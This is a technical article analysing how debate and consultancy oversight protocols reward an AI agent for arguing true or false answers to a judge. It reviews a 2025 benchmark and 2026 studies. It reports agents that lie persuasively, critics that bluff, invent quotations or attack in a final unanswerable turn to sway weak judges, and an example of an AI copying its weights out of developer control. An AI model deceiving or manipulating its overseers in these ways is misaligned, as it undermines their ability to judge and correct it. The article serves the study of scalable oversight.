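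Damani and colleagues found a related problem when training models to state their confidence. Their reward is 1 for a correct answer, minus a penalty for misplaced confidence, and they show that the penalty has to come from a bounded rule. Suppose a model's best answer has a 50% chance of being right. With a log penalty, giving that answer with 50% confidence earns $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$ on average. Giving an answer that is certain to be wrong, with zero confidence, earns 0, so the model does better by being wrong on purpose. With the Brier penalty, the honest attempt earns 0.25 on average and the deliberate error still earns 0. Their model is rewarded for its own forecast rather than for persuading a judge, but in both settings an unbounded score can outweigh everything else we care about.

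One fix is to keep log scores and clip the judge's probabilities, for example to between 0.01 and 0.99. This limits the ASD to 4.6 and, at $\beta = 1$, limits $q$ to 0.99. Clipping at 0.001 and 0.999 instead raises these limits to 6.9 and 0.999. The scoring rule then includes the clipping point, so anyone who reports $\beta$ should also report the clipping point.

### The ceiling on q with Brier scores

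Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues use a Brier score equal to minus the sum of the squared errors on both answers, so each score lies between −2 and 0 and the ASD lies between −2 and 2. At $\beta = 1$, the odds of arguing the truth are therefore at most $e^2$, or about 7.4, and $q$ must lie between 0.119 and 0.881. The textbook section *13.5 Exploration and Exploitation* happens to illustrate softmax with the same numbers. At a temperature of 1, an agent chooses an action worth 2 less than the better one about 14% as often, or in 12% of all its choices.

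So even if the judge fully believed every truth and fully rejected every lie, this model would have the agent lie 12% of the time. The 12% follows from combining Brier scores with $\beta = 1$, as the benchmark does for all its results, and isn't evidence about any agent. For $q$ to reach 0.9 at the largest possible ASD, $\beta$ must be at most 0.910, and the limit falls to 0.435 for 0.99 and about 0.29 for 0.999.

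Simultaneous debate shows where the ceiling starts to matter, because with log scores and $\beta = 1$ the agent simply matches the judge:

| Judge's probability for the truth | $q$, log scores, $\beta = 1$ | $q$, Brier scores, $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.599 |
| 0.8 | 0.800 | 0.769 |
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.832 |
| 0.99 | 0.990 | 0.877 |
| 1 | 1 (in the limit) | 0.881 |

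Log and Brier scores give almost the same $q$ when the judge is unsure. They differ more when the judge is confident, which is when we most want to tell a good protocol from an excellent one. If the judge's confidence in the truth rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the agent lies a tenth as often with log scores, but with Brier scores the rate falls only from 17% to 12%.

Another common version of the Brier score, which Damani and colleagues use, counts the squared error on only one answer, which halves every score. The ASD then lies between −1 and 1, and at $\beta = 1$, $q$ ranges only from 0.269 to 0.731. We need $\beta = 0.5$ to get the same predictions as the two-answer version gives at $\beta = 1$.

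### Two formulas for the Brier difference

The benchmark paper gives its Brier formula in a footnote:

$$\text{ASD} = -|(p_T, p_F) - (1, 0)|^2 + |(p_T, p_F) - (0, 1)|^2$$

Expanding the squares leaves $2(p_T - p_F)$, which is 0.40 in the running example. But this formula treats $p_T$ and $p_F$ as a single forecast, although they come from different runs and needn't sum to one.

Scoring each run separately gives a different result. When the agent argues the truth, the judge gives $p_T$ to the true answer and $1 - p_T$ to the false one, so the agent's score is $-2(1-p_T)^2$. When it argues the lie, its score is $-2(1-p_F)^2$. The difference is

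$$\text{ASD} = 2(1-p_F)^2 - 2(1-p_T)^2 = 2(p_T - p_F)(2 - p_T - p_F)$$

In the example the two scores are −0.08 and −0.32, so the ASD is 0.24.

The last expression is the footnote formula multiplied by $2 - p_T - p_F$. In simultaneous debate, $p_T + p_F = 1$, so this factor is 1 and the formulas agree. When the judge would believe almost any answer the agent argues, both probabilities are near 1 and the factor is close to zero. If $p_T = 0.99$ and $p_F = 0.9$, the footnote formula gives 0.18 and separate scoring gives 0.02. At $\beta = 0.1$, the agent then argues the truth 86% of the time by the footnote formula and 55% by separate scoring. In consultancy, the judge may believe whichever side is argued, so the choice of formula can change how consultancy compares with debate.

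Separate scoring fits the paper's definition of the ASD as the difference between what the agent earns in the two runs. The footnote formula is also a reasonable reward, though it isn't really a Brier score. It is twice the difference we would get if the reward were the judge's probability, as in Roger's open consultancy. According to the paper, its Python package, SOlib, calculates both log and Brier versions of the ASD. Anyone comparing new results with the published ones would need to check which Brier formula the code uses.

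### Choosing β

The scoring rule is set before the temperature because it determines the largest possible ASD, which depends on the base of the logarithm or the version of the Brier score, and on any clipping. The largest ASD is 2 for either formula in the last section, 1 if the reward is the judge's probability, and 4.6 for natural log scores with probabilities clipped at 0.01 and 0.99.

Next we pick a reference difference $D$ and decide how often the agent should take the higher-scoring side when the scores differ by that much. Solving the softmax rule for β gives

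$$\beta = \frac{D}{\log\frac{q}{1-q}}$$

With Brier scores, $D = 1$ is a convenient reference because it is half the maximum and corresponds to a simultaneous debate in which the judge gives the truth a probability of 0.75. If we think the agent would argue the truth 90% of the time there, β is $1/\log 9$, or 0.455. At the maximum ASD of 2, the same agent argues the truth 98.8% of the time. We can also check β against the bound on the agent's average loss per question, which is about $0.28\beta$, or 0.13 points here. A loss that large may be too much for an agent that has trained for a long time on this score.

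The reference difference shouldn't come from the results of the protocols being compared, because dividing each protocol's ASD by its own average would erase the differences we want to measure. The same β should apply to every protocol, unless there is a separate reason to think agents respond to one of them less reliably.

A value of β chosen for one rule also can't be converted to another by a fixed factor. Suppose we set β separately for each rule so that the agent argues the truth 90% of the time in the running example. The predictions then match there and diverge elsewhere:

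| $p_T$ | $p_F$ | Log scores, $\beta = 0.131$ | Footnote formula, $\beta = 0.182$ | Separate Brier scores, $\beta = 0.109$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | above 0.999 | 0.73 | 0.96 |

In the last row, the judge distrusts the agent whatever it argues. With log scores, going from 0.01 to 0.1 is a tenfold gain, so the agent almost always argues the side with 0.1. The footnote formula uses only the difference of 0.09, which is the same as in the row above. All three rules give the higher score to the same side of any single question, so they converge as β approaches zero, but at ordinary temperatures the choice of rule matters about as much as β does.

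Since the choice of $q$ at the reference difference is partly a guess, it's better to report results for a range of β. *Boundedly Rational Meta-Learning in Sequential Consumer Choice* (2026), a study of how people choose between airlines, plots how well its softmax models fit at temperatures from 0.1 to 5 as a robustness check. That range wouldn't suit Brier scores here, because at $\beta = 5$ even a perfect protocol raises $q$ only to 0.60. A more useful range comes from varying the assumed reliability $q$. At $D = 1$, values of $q$ of 0.6, 0.75, 0.9 and 0.99 correspond to β of 2.47, 0.91, 0.455 and 0.218. If a conclusion holds across all four, we don't need to know β precisely; otherwise, the value at which it changes is worth reporting. Records of agents choosing their own side would let us estimate β and narrow the range.

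### Other uses of β and of "temperature"

Much of the literature uses β for the *inverse* temperature, which multiplies the scores instead of dividing them. *Parameter estimation in softmax decision-making models with linear objective functions* (2015) writes the temperature as τ and notes that β sometimes stands for $1/\tau$ in reinforcement learning. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) uses β this way in defining a Boltzmann policy. Confusing the two conventions can cause a large error. In the running example with log scores, $\beta = 10$ gives $q = 0.507$ if β is a temperature and 0.947 if it is an inverse temperature. The conventions agree at $\beta = 1$, so a test at that value won't reveal the error. Raising β is a quick check, because $q$ should move toward one half if β is a temperature.

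Language models also have a *sampling temperature*, which is a different quantity and does not involve the judge's score. To produce each token (a word or part of a word), the model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, divides the logits by the sampling temperature, and applies a softmax to turn them into probabilities. *A Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning Framework for Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) describes how the model always picks the token with the largest logit at a sampling temperature of 0, uses its own probabilities at 1, and picks uniformly from the vocabulary at infinity.

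An agent with a sampling temperature of 0 can therefore have a high β. It gives the same answer every time it sees the same prompt, but that answer may be the lower-scoring one. The randomness in the softmax model then comes from differences between questions, as described earlier. An agent with a sampling temperature of 1 can still take the higher-scoring side almost every time if its logits strongly favor that side.

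The two temperatures are linked in one special case, where the agent picks its side by producing a single token and the gap between the logits for "true" and "false" is always $k$ times the ASD. β then equals the sampling temperature divided by $k$. In the running example, an agent that argues the truth 64% of the time at a sampling temperature of 1 has a β of 0.5. Halving the sampling temperature halves β to 0.25 and raises $q$ to 0.76. But we can't assume that the logit gap is proportional to the ASD. And if the agent reasons at length before choosing, the sampling temperature also affects every token of its reasoning, so the effect on its choice is hard to predict.

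Changing the sampling temperature can also change the scores. *Probability Bounding* (2025) cites work by Renze and Erhan in which language models' performance fell rapidly above a sampling temperature of 1 and their text became incoherent at 1.6. An agent that writes incoherent arguments will persuade the judge less, whichever side it argues, so $p_T$ and $p_F$ will shift along with $q$. Experimenters studying β should hold the sampling temperature fixed and report it separately.

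## Using the model to compare oversight protocols

With a scoring rule and a temperature, we can predict how a protocol will perform when the agent picks its own side. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues define two averages for this. The *expected agent score*, or EAS, is what the agent earns on average:

$$\text{EAS} = q\,s_T + (1-q)\,s_F$$

The *expected judge score*, or EJS, averages the judge's accuracy score in the same way:

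$$\text{EJS} = q\,j_T + (1-q)\,j_F$$

Here $j_T$ is the judge's score when the agent argues the truth, and $j_F$ is the judge's score when the agent lies. With log scores, both are the logarithm of the probability the judge gives to the true answer, so $j_T = \log p_T$ and $j_F = \log(1-p_F)$. The agent earns the same score as the judge when it argues the truth, but when it lies, it gains by making the judge less accurate.

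In the running example, where $p_T = 0.8$ and $p_F = 0.6$, the EAS is −0.35 and the EJS is −0.52 at $\beta = 1$. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues treat the EAS as a measure of the agent's capability, and the EJS as a combined measure of capability and alignment. But both depend on $\beta$. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 raises the EAS to −0.24 and the EJS to −0.26, even though the agent's arguments and the judge's reactions to them stay the same. The ASD stays at 0.288 because it doesn't involve $q$.

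### The 2025 benchmark

The benchmark used 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The agent needed a wrong answer to defend for each question, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet listed plausible mistakes, drafted at least three wrong solutions and chose the most convincing one. Its instructions specified conceptual mistakes, such as confusing "more" with "less", because an agent with a calculator would be unlikely to get the arithmetic wrong.

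The five agent set-ups were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one. GPT-4o mini was the judge and had no calculator. The prompts told agents to argue for their assigned answer whether or not they thought it was true.

Besides consultancy and debate, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested two simpler protocols. In NaiveJudge, the judge answers alone, and the agent's score depends on how much the judge already agrees with its side. In Propaganda, the judge reads one argument and can't ask questions, which resembles training a model on human ratings of its answers. All scores are Brier scores, and $\beta = 1$ throughout. In the table, the ASD and EJS columns give the published averages, and $q$ comes from applying the softmax rule to each average ASD.

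| Protocol | ASD | $q$ | EJS |
|---|---|---|---|
| NaiveJudge | 1.235 | 0.775 | −0.238 |
| Propaganda | 1.229 | 0.774 | −0.341 |
| Consultancy, judge starts, 2 turns | 0.367 | 0.591 | −0.545 |
| Consultancy, judge starts, 4 turns | 0.283 | 0.570 | −0.626 |
| Consultancy, agent starts, 2 turns | 0.348 | 0.586 | −0.562 |
| Consultancy, agent starts, 4 turns | 0.327 | 0.581 | −0.629 |
| Debate, sequential, 2 turns | 1.387 | 0.800 | −0.151 |
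| Debate, sequential, 4 turns | 1.366 | 0.797 | −0.156 |
| Debate, simultaneous, 2 turns | 1.383 | 0.799 | −0.158 |
| Debate, simultaneous, 4 turns | 1.423 | 0.806 | −0.142 |

Debate has the highest ASD and EJS, but its lead over the judge alone is small. In NaiveJudge and in simultaneous debate between identical debaters, the judge's belief doesn't depend on which side we call the agent's, so if the judge gives the truth a probability $p$, the Brier ASD is $4p - 2$. The judge alone had an average ASD of 1.235, so it gave the truth an average probability of 0.81. Simultaneous debate raised this to 0.85 with two turns and 0.86 with four.

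Consultancy did much worse than the judge alone. A judge who answered 50/50 to every question would score −0.5 on this Brier scale, and all four versions of consultancy score below that. This is partly because the modelled consultant lies about 42% of the time at $\beta = 1$. But the ASD is also low, so the judge must have believed the lies nearly as readily as the truth. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suspect that conversation makes this judge easier to manipulate, since Propaganda, which is the same protocol without the judge's questions, has a much higher ASD.

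That may be a weakness of the judge more than of consultancy. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes an earlier experiment in which the AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. A judge that assigns a probability of 0.9 to whichever answer the consultant defends produces an ASD of zero. The researchers trained a better-calibrated judge for their next study, but the benchmark used GPT-4o mini with only basic prompting.

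Neither changing the number of turns nor having debaters speak in sequence made a significant difference. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues note that the questions may have been too simple for extra rounds to help, and they describe the experiment as small and demonstrative.

The models are also old. OpenAI introduced the judge, GPT‑4o mini, in July 2024 (*GPT‑4o mini*, 2024). Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists February 19, 2026 as the retirement date of Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Anthropic had scheduled this version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to retire in October 2025. Nobody can now rerun the Claude parts of the experiment through Anthropic's standard service, and the results may not hold for current models.

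### Debate with weak judges in 2026

Several 2026 studies tested newer models, though none measured the ASD as the benchmark defines it. In the closest, a preprint, Elasky and colleagues found that debate beat open consultancy on three of five pairs of a strong debater and a weaker judge. Those three included Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 as judge, and Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash as judge. A later version, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), adds mathematics problems and reports gains on five of eight combinations of models and subject.

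Elasky and colleagues scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. A commenter objected that this measure gives higher scores to judges that accept and reject about equally often, so debate could look better even if every verdict were random. They replied with a second measure, Youden's J, which is the rate at which the judge accepts right solutions minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. J is zero for random verdicts.

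J is very close to an ASD. If the agent earns 1 when the judge accepts its solution and 0 otherwise, J is the average reward for right solutions minus the average reward for wrong ones. However, J takes its right and wrong solutions from different questions, whereas the ASD compares both sides of the same question. A judge who always agreed with the Opus consultant would have been right 60.8% of the time, but J would be zero, just as the ASD is zero under OpenTrust.

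Elasky and colleagues report changes in balanced accuracy, and doubling these gives the changes in J. On the problems where debate helped, J rose by 0.26 to 0.29 for logic and code and by about 0.12 for mathematics. Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions, so debate worked mainly by lowering $p_F$.

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims. With gpt-oss-120B as debater and gpt-oss-20B as judge on code, neither condition held. Among the correct verdicts reviewed, this judge had done its own checking in 67–82% of those from consultancy but only 16–31% of those from debate. Judges that benefited from debate still depended heavily on the critic. With one pair of models, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong.

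The same commenter called the protocol a scaffolded grader rather than adversarial debate because the critic could agree with a solution. Elasky and colleagues accepted that it isn't adversarial. Their results therefore show how much a weak judge gains from a critic trying to be right, which may be more than it gains from a critic trying to win.

Results for fixed, opposing sides are less encouraging. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied expert-level questions on which two models disagreed and one was right. After a standard debate, the judge was right 49.2% of the time, about the same as guessing between the two answers. If a debater's reward were 1 for winning and 0 for losing, the average ASD would be about −0.02, and truth would have no advantage. Accuracy rose to 62.1% when the models could change their minds and looked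 for the source of their disagreement. However, the researchers assume that the models generally follow the instruction to seek the truth, so this result doesn't show how well the second protocol would work with agents that only try to persuade.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared judges before and after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. This is close to the benchmark's comparison of debate with NaiveJudge. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate and stayed about the same after consultancy. However, the debate group started below chance, so it had more room to improve than the consultancy group.

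For AI judges, the effect varied widely. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (not a statistically significant drop), and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. With this much variation, the benchmark's small gain over the judge alone, measured with one judge model, is weak evidence that debate helps weak judges in general. The benchmark's low result for consultancy fits the newer studies better. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell significantly after consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%.

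### How the temperature can reverse a ranking

The choice of β can change which protocol has the higher EJS, even when the measured probabilities stay the same. With log scores, the ASD is 0.29 for the consultancy in our running example and $\log 3$, or 1.10, for a simultaneous debate in which the judge gives the truth a probability of 0.75. Debate has the higher ASD at every temperature.

The EJS for debate is $\log 0.75$, or −0.29, whichever side the agent takes. The EJS for consultancy depends on how often the agent lies:

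| $\beta$ | $q$ in consultancy | EJS, consultancy | EJS, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| infinite | 0.500 | −0.57 | −0.29 |
| 1 | 0.571 | −0.52 | −0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.640 | −0.47 | −0.29 |
| 0.1 | 0.947 | −0.26 | −0.29 |
| near 0 | near 1 | −0.22 | −0.29 |

The ranking reverses at a β of about 0.126, where the consultant argues the truth 91% of the time. Below that temperature, consultancy has the higher EJS. A truthful consultant gets the judge to 0.8, while debate gets the judge only to 0.75 because an opponent always argues for the lie. The ranking by Brier score also reverses, at a β of 0.155 with the footnote formula and 0.093 with separate scoring.

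This calculation illustrates Roger's argument for open consultancy, but the argument depends on the agent responding very strongly to a small gap. At $\beta = 0.1$, the consultant lies about 5% of the time. If the real gap is 0.3 lower than the measured one, because of a measurement error or a judge who is easier to fool, the same agent lies about 53% of the time. If it is 0.6 lower, that rises to about 96%. Such errors would matter less in the debate, which is a reason to report the ASD alongside the EJS.

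The benchmark's own EJS ranking could change in a similar way. The EJS of simultaneous debate and of NaiveJudge doesn't depend on $\beta$, but Propaganda's does. At $\beta = 1$, the agent lies in roughly 23% of Propaganda runs, and with Brier scores $q$ can't exceed 0.881 under any protocol. At a lower temperature, Propaganda's EJS might well overtake NaiveJudge's. We can't tell from the published averages, because we would need to know how the ASD varies between questions.

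### Why averages mislead

The softmax rule is nonlinear, so applying it to an average ASD doesn't give the average of $q$. Suppose a protocol has an ASD of 0.6 on nine questions and −2 on a tenth. The average ASD is 0.34, which gives $q = 0.97$ at $\beta = 0.1$. If we instead apply the rule to each question, the agent argues the truth 99.8% of the time on the first nine and almost never on the tenth. The average of $q$ is therefore 0.90, so the agent lies on 10% of questions rather than the 3% predicted from the average ASD.

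The tenth question lowers the average ASD by 0.26, but the other nine keep it well above zero. The agent, however, chooses a side for each question separately, so a large reward for honesty on one question gives it no reason to be honest on another.

At $\beta = 1$ the error in this example is small and in the opposite direction. The average ASD gives 0.584, while the true figure is 0.593. The curve is nearly straight over most of the range at that temperature, so differences between the questions hardly affect the result. The error grows as $\beta$ falls.

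We can bound the error in the benchmark table's $q$ values. A Brier ASD lies between −2 and 2, so each published average limits the mean of $q$ to a range. At $\beta = 1$, the mean lies between 0.75 and 0.81 for the debate protocols, between 0.72 and 0.77 for NaiveJudge, and between 0.53 and 0.60 for consultancy. Consultancy is clearly the worst, but the ranges for debate and NaiveJudge overlap, so an agent might not argue the truth more often in debate than under NaiveJudge.

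At $\beta = 0.1$, the averages constrain the mean $q$ much less. An average ASD of 1.4, typical of debate, is compatible with any mean $q$ from 0.75 to almost 1. The mean would be 0.75 if the ASD were 2 on 74% of questions and −0.31 on the rest, so that the agent lied on about a quarter of them. For consultancy, with an average ASD of 0.33, the mean $q$ could be anywhere from 0.31 to 0.96. These ranges overlap, so even the large gap in average ASD between debate and consultancy doesn't guarantee that debate has the higher mean $q$ for an agent this sensitive to its score.

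The remedy is to calculate $q$ for every question and then average the results. As β approaches zero, this average approaches the share of questions on which the truth scores higher, with ties counting as half. In that limit, the size of the score difference doesn't matter, so a protocol can have an excellent average ASD and still fail often when the agent is highly sensitive to scores.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues call for future work on the worst-case ASD because they worry about rare, catastrophic actions by very capable AIs. Their example is a single piece of vulnerable code that lets an AI copy its own weights out of the developer's control. In the ten-question example, the average of 0.34 hides a worst case of −2.

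The worst case also has problems as a summary. It comes from a single question, so one odd verdict by a noisy judge can determine it, and it tends to fall as researchers add more questions even if the protocol hasn't changed. It also measures how strongly the agent is rewarded for lying, not how much harm the lie does. At $\beta = 0.01$, an agent lies more than 99.99% of the time when the ASD is −0.1, so a small negative ASD on a dangerous question can matter more than an ASD of −2 on a trivial one. It would help to report the share of questions with a negative ASD as well, and to repeat the runs on the worst questions to see if the result holds.

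### Do stronger debaters raise the ASD?

In the benchmark's debates, agents with a higher EAS also had a higher ASD, with fitted slopes from 0.67 to 1.96 across the four versions of debate. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues take this as a sign that debate will keep rewarding the truth as models become more capable, though they say it is no guarantee. Because the ASD is part of the EAS, this result is less valuable than it would be if the EAS measured capability independently.

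To see this, we can rewrite the softmax rule as $q = \frac12 + \frac12\tanh\frac{\text{ASD}}{2\beta}$, where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. Putting this into the definition of the EAS gives

$$\text{EAS} = \frac{s_T + s_F}{2} + \frac{\text{ASD}}{2}\tanh\frac{\text{ASD}}{2\beta}$$

This formula follows from the definitions in the benchmark paper, though it doesn't appear there. The first term is the agent's average score over the two sides, which is a reasonable measure of persuasiveness. The second term is never negative and grows with the size of the ASD. So if two agents are equally persuasive on average and both score higher when they argue the truth, the one with the larger ASD must have the higher EAS.

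In simultaneous debate, the first term also depends on the ASD. With Brier scores it equals $-\frac12 - \frac{\text{ASD}^2}{8}$, so for each question

$$\text{EAS} = -\frac12 - \frac{\text{ASD}^2}{8} + \frac{\text{ASD}}{2}\tanh\frac{\text{ASD}}{2\beta}$$

Changing the sign of the ASD leaves the EAS unchanged. At $\beta = 1$, the EAS is −0.29 whether the judge gives the truth a probability of 0.9 or 0.1, although the ASD is +1.6 in the first case and −1.6 in the second. On a single question, then, the EAS measures how confident the judge was, not whether a capable agent helped the judge find the truth.

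For questions where the ASD is positive, even the direction of the relationship depends on β:

| ASD | Judge's probability for the truth | EAS, $\beta = 1$ | EAS, infinite $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.75 | −0.39 | −0.63 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.24 | −1.00 |

The EAS rises with the ASD over the whole range when $\beta$ is below about 1.56, as it is at $\beta = 1$. The EAS falls as the ASD rises over the whole range when $\beta$ is above 2, which includes the case of infinite $\beta$, where a coin toss assigns the sides. A researcher could therefore find from the same verdicts that "stronger" debaters face either larger or smaller rewards for honesty, depending only on the assumed temperature.

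Around an ASD of 1.4 at $\beta = 1$, this algebra implies that ASD rises by about 5.7 per unit of EAS, but the published slopes for simultaneous debate are only 0.67 and 1.59. The formula describes single questions, whereas the published slopes compare each agent's averages over many questions, which also depend on how widely the agent's ASD varies from question to question. So the built-in link doesn't prove that the published trend is an artifact, but we can't treat the trend as independent evidence that capability helps.

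Each line is also based on only five agent set-ups. The four versions of consultancy have slopes ranging from −7.16 to 6.82, with no significant trend, and Propaganda has a slope of 12.06. Slopes this unstable would be a poor basis for predicting what happens with much stronger agents, even if the EAS were a clean measure.

A better test measures the debaters' skill separately, for example by how often they beat a fixed set of opponents. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) measured skill by win rates against versions of the same model from different stages of training. Judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points after debate training. In simultaneous debate, a more accurate judge generally means a higher ASD, so this result supports the claim without being circular.

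The 2026 experiments on mathematics and code had more mixed results. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* sampled many solutions and critiques from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and kept those that scored best with a weaker judge. On coding problems, selecting solutions with only the judge and no critic made them more convincing but less accurate, and adding a critic removed this effect. Selecting stronger critiques made no further detectable difference. Arcadia Alignment warns that its method would miss small effects and that its questions may have been too easy to need a stronger critic.

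Training the critic can even make the judge less accurate. In *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, a critic learned to attack every solution in harsh language, and a weak Llama judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In one version, the critic first agreed with the solution and then denounced it in the final turn, when the other debater could no longer reply. Yet the solutions kept getting more accurate, probably because the critic lowered the scores of right and wrong solutions alike, so right ones still scored higher. The judge can therefore become less accurate while the agent keeps its incentive to propose correct solutions, so the ASD and the EJS need to be measured separately.

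Kenton and colleagues avoided the worst of this by limiting the length of critiques, and their judge stayed about as accurate during training as it was at the start. When they weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words, the critic began to bluff and invent quotations. Letting the first debater answer the critique recovered most of the lost accuracy. In these experiments, stronger debaters helped only under rules that stopped them from exploiting the judge.

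## What the rule assumes about the agent

The softmax rule has one adjustable parameter, β, so everything else about the agent is an assumption. The rule assumes that the agent knows both scores and cares about nothing else. It also assumes that mistakes get rarer as the score difference grows, that only this difference matters, and that one β fits every question. Each of these assumptions can fail, and the fixes range from adding another parameter to replacing the rule.

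### Knowing both scores

The agent has usually never seen the measured scores. Using the ASD to predict its choice therefore assumes that the agent can foresee, with some random error, which β accounts for, how this judge would respond to each argument.

Roger's toy model of noisy arguments shows what can go wrong. In *Open consultancy*, the true side's convincingness is normally distributed with a small positive mean $m$, and the false side's with mean $-m$. Both have the same standard deviation σ, which is much larger than $m$. Roger also assumes that the two random variations are independent, that the agent can't predict them, and that hearing the arguments side by side doesn't change how convincing either one is.

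Suppose $m$ is a tenth of σ. The false argument is then more convincing on 44% of questions. The agent's best policy is still to argue the truth every time, so $q = 1$. But if we ran each side once per question and applied the softmax rule, with β near zero, to each measured difference, we would predict that the agent argues the truth only 56% of the time. Applying the rule to the average difference, $2m$, gives the right answer.

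The earlier advice to calculate $q$ question by question holds only when the agent can foresee how the questions differ. When part of the difference comes from the judge's unpredictability, we should run each question several times and average the scores for each side before applying the rule.

In another of Roger's toy models, the judge reads only Spanish. The agent doesn't know this, and supports its answers with quotations from a large set of texts. A Spanish quotation for the true side convinces the judge completely, and any other quotation leaves the judge at 50%. On nearly every question the measured ASD is zero, so the softmax rule predicts that the agent is equally likely to argue either side. But Roger's agent always argues the truth, in case the judge can understand the text it quotes.

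That conclusion holds only if the agent is very sensitive to small differences in reward. If 2% of the texts are in Spanish and the reward is the judge's probability, arguing the truth earns about 0.01 more on average. An agent with $\beta = 0.1$ would then argue the truth 52.5% of the time, and even one with $\beta = 0.01$ would do so only 73% of the time.

The agent may also not know which answer is true. Roger's example is a mathematical statement that only a long calculation can settle, where the agent does best to calculate first and then pick a side. Suppose an agent can't calculate that far, guesses the true answer correctly 90% of the time, and expects each answer to score as it would if the guess were right. If it would argue the truth 94.7% of the time when it knows which answer is true, it now does so about 86% of the time ($0.9 \times 0.947 + 0.1 \times 0.053$). Changing β won't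 remove the extra errors, because they come from wrong guesses.

### Caring about nothing else

The rule predicts an even split under OpenTrust. But when Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose its answer, it argued for the correct one more than 90% of the time, so something other than the score was affecting its choice.

The simplest repair is to add the agent's leaning $L$, its odds of arguing the truth in a tie:

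$$\frac{q}{1-q} = L\,\exp(\text{ASD}/\beta)$$

Even an agent with a strong habit of honesty will usually argue the lie if the lie scores higher and the agent is sensitive enough to its score. For example, an agent that argues the truth 90% of the time in a tie has $L = 9$. If the scores in the running example are swapped, so that the lie earns 0.288 more, this agent still argues the truth 87% of the time at $\beta = 1$, but only 34% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$ and 3% at $\beta = 0.05$.

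We could also model honesty as something the agent values, worth $h$ points on the same scale as the score. The odds are then $\exp((\text{ASD} + h)/\beta)$. With $h = 0.22$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this agent behaves like the one with $L = 9$. At $\beta = 0.05$, however, it argues the truth 20% of the time, while the agent with $L = 9$ does so only 3% of the time. If $h$ were 0.3, which is more than the lie gains, the agent would become more truthful as $\beta$ fell. Choices made at one temperature therefore can't distinguish a habit of honesty from valuing honesty, even though the two can lead to opposite predictions about how the agent changes at a lower $\beta$.

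Neither version describes an agent that would refuse to lie however much it stood to gain. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, propose preferences of this kind that give shutdown instructions priority over any amount of success at other tasks. If honesty had the same priority over persuasion, $q$ would be 1 whatever the ASD, and no finite $h$ could produce that result for every possible score.

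### Fewer mistakes when more is at stake

A softmax agent rarely picks the worse side when the difference between the two sides is large. The idea comes from experiments on perception. People asked which of two lights is brighter seldom err when one is much brighter, and they guess when the two are nearly equal. In *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005) contrast such errors with "trembles", which are equally likely however much is at stake.

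Under a rule with trembles, the agent takes the higher-scoring side, except that with a fixed probability it tosses a coin to decide. In reinforcement learning this is called epsilon-greedy choice. The table compares it with softmax and with normally distributed noise (the *probit* rule), with each set so that the agent lies 10% of the time in the running example.

| ASD | Lies, fixed error rate | Lies, softmax, $\beta = 0.131$ | Lies, normal noise |
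|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10% | 48% | 48% |
| 0.288 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.6 | 10% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| 1.10 | 10% | 0.02% | 0.00005% |

With a fixed error rate of 10%, improving a protocol changes how often the agent lies only if it changes which side scores higher. Moving the ASD from −0.01 to 0.01 cuts lying from 90% to 10%, while moving it from 0.01 to 1.10 leaves lying at 10%. A fixed rate seems wrong for an agent estimating how a judge will react, but it reasonably describes errors unrelated to the judge, such as misreading which answer is which.

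Such errors can even come from the experiment. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, found that their software had silently replaced empty replies with a fixed move, regardless of what a good move would have earned. These replacements made up 29.7% of the recorded moves in a bluffing game.

We can combine the two kinds of error by letting the agent follow softmax on most questions and toss a coin on the rest. If it tosses a coin on 2% of questions, it lies at least 1% of the time however large the ASD is. If we ignore these lapses, we can overestimate β, because a few careless errors on easy questions make the agent look much less sensitive to the ASD than it is. For example, a softmax agent without lapses lies 1% of the time at an ASD of 1.10 only if $\beta = 0.239$. If the agent actually has $\beta = 0.131$ and occasional lapses,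 it lies about 11% of the time in the running example, but using 0.239 predicts 23%.

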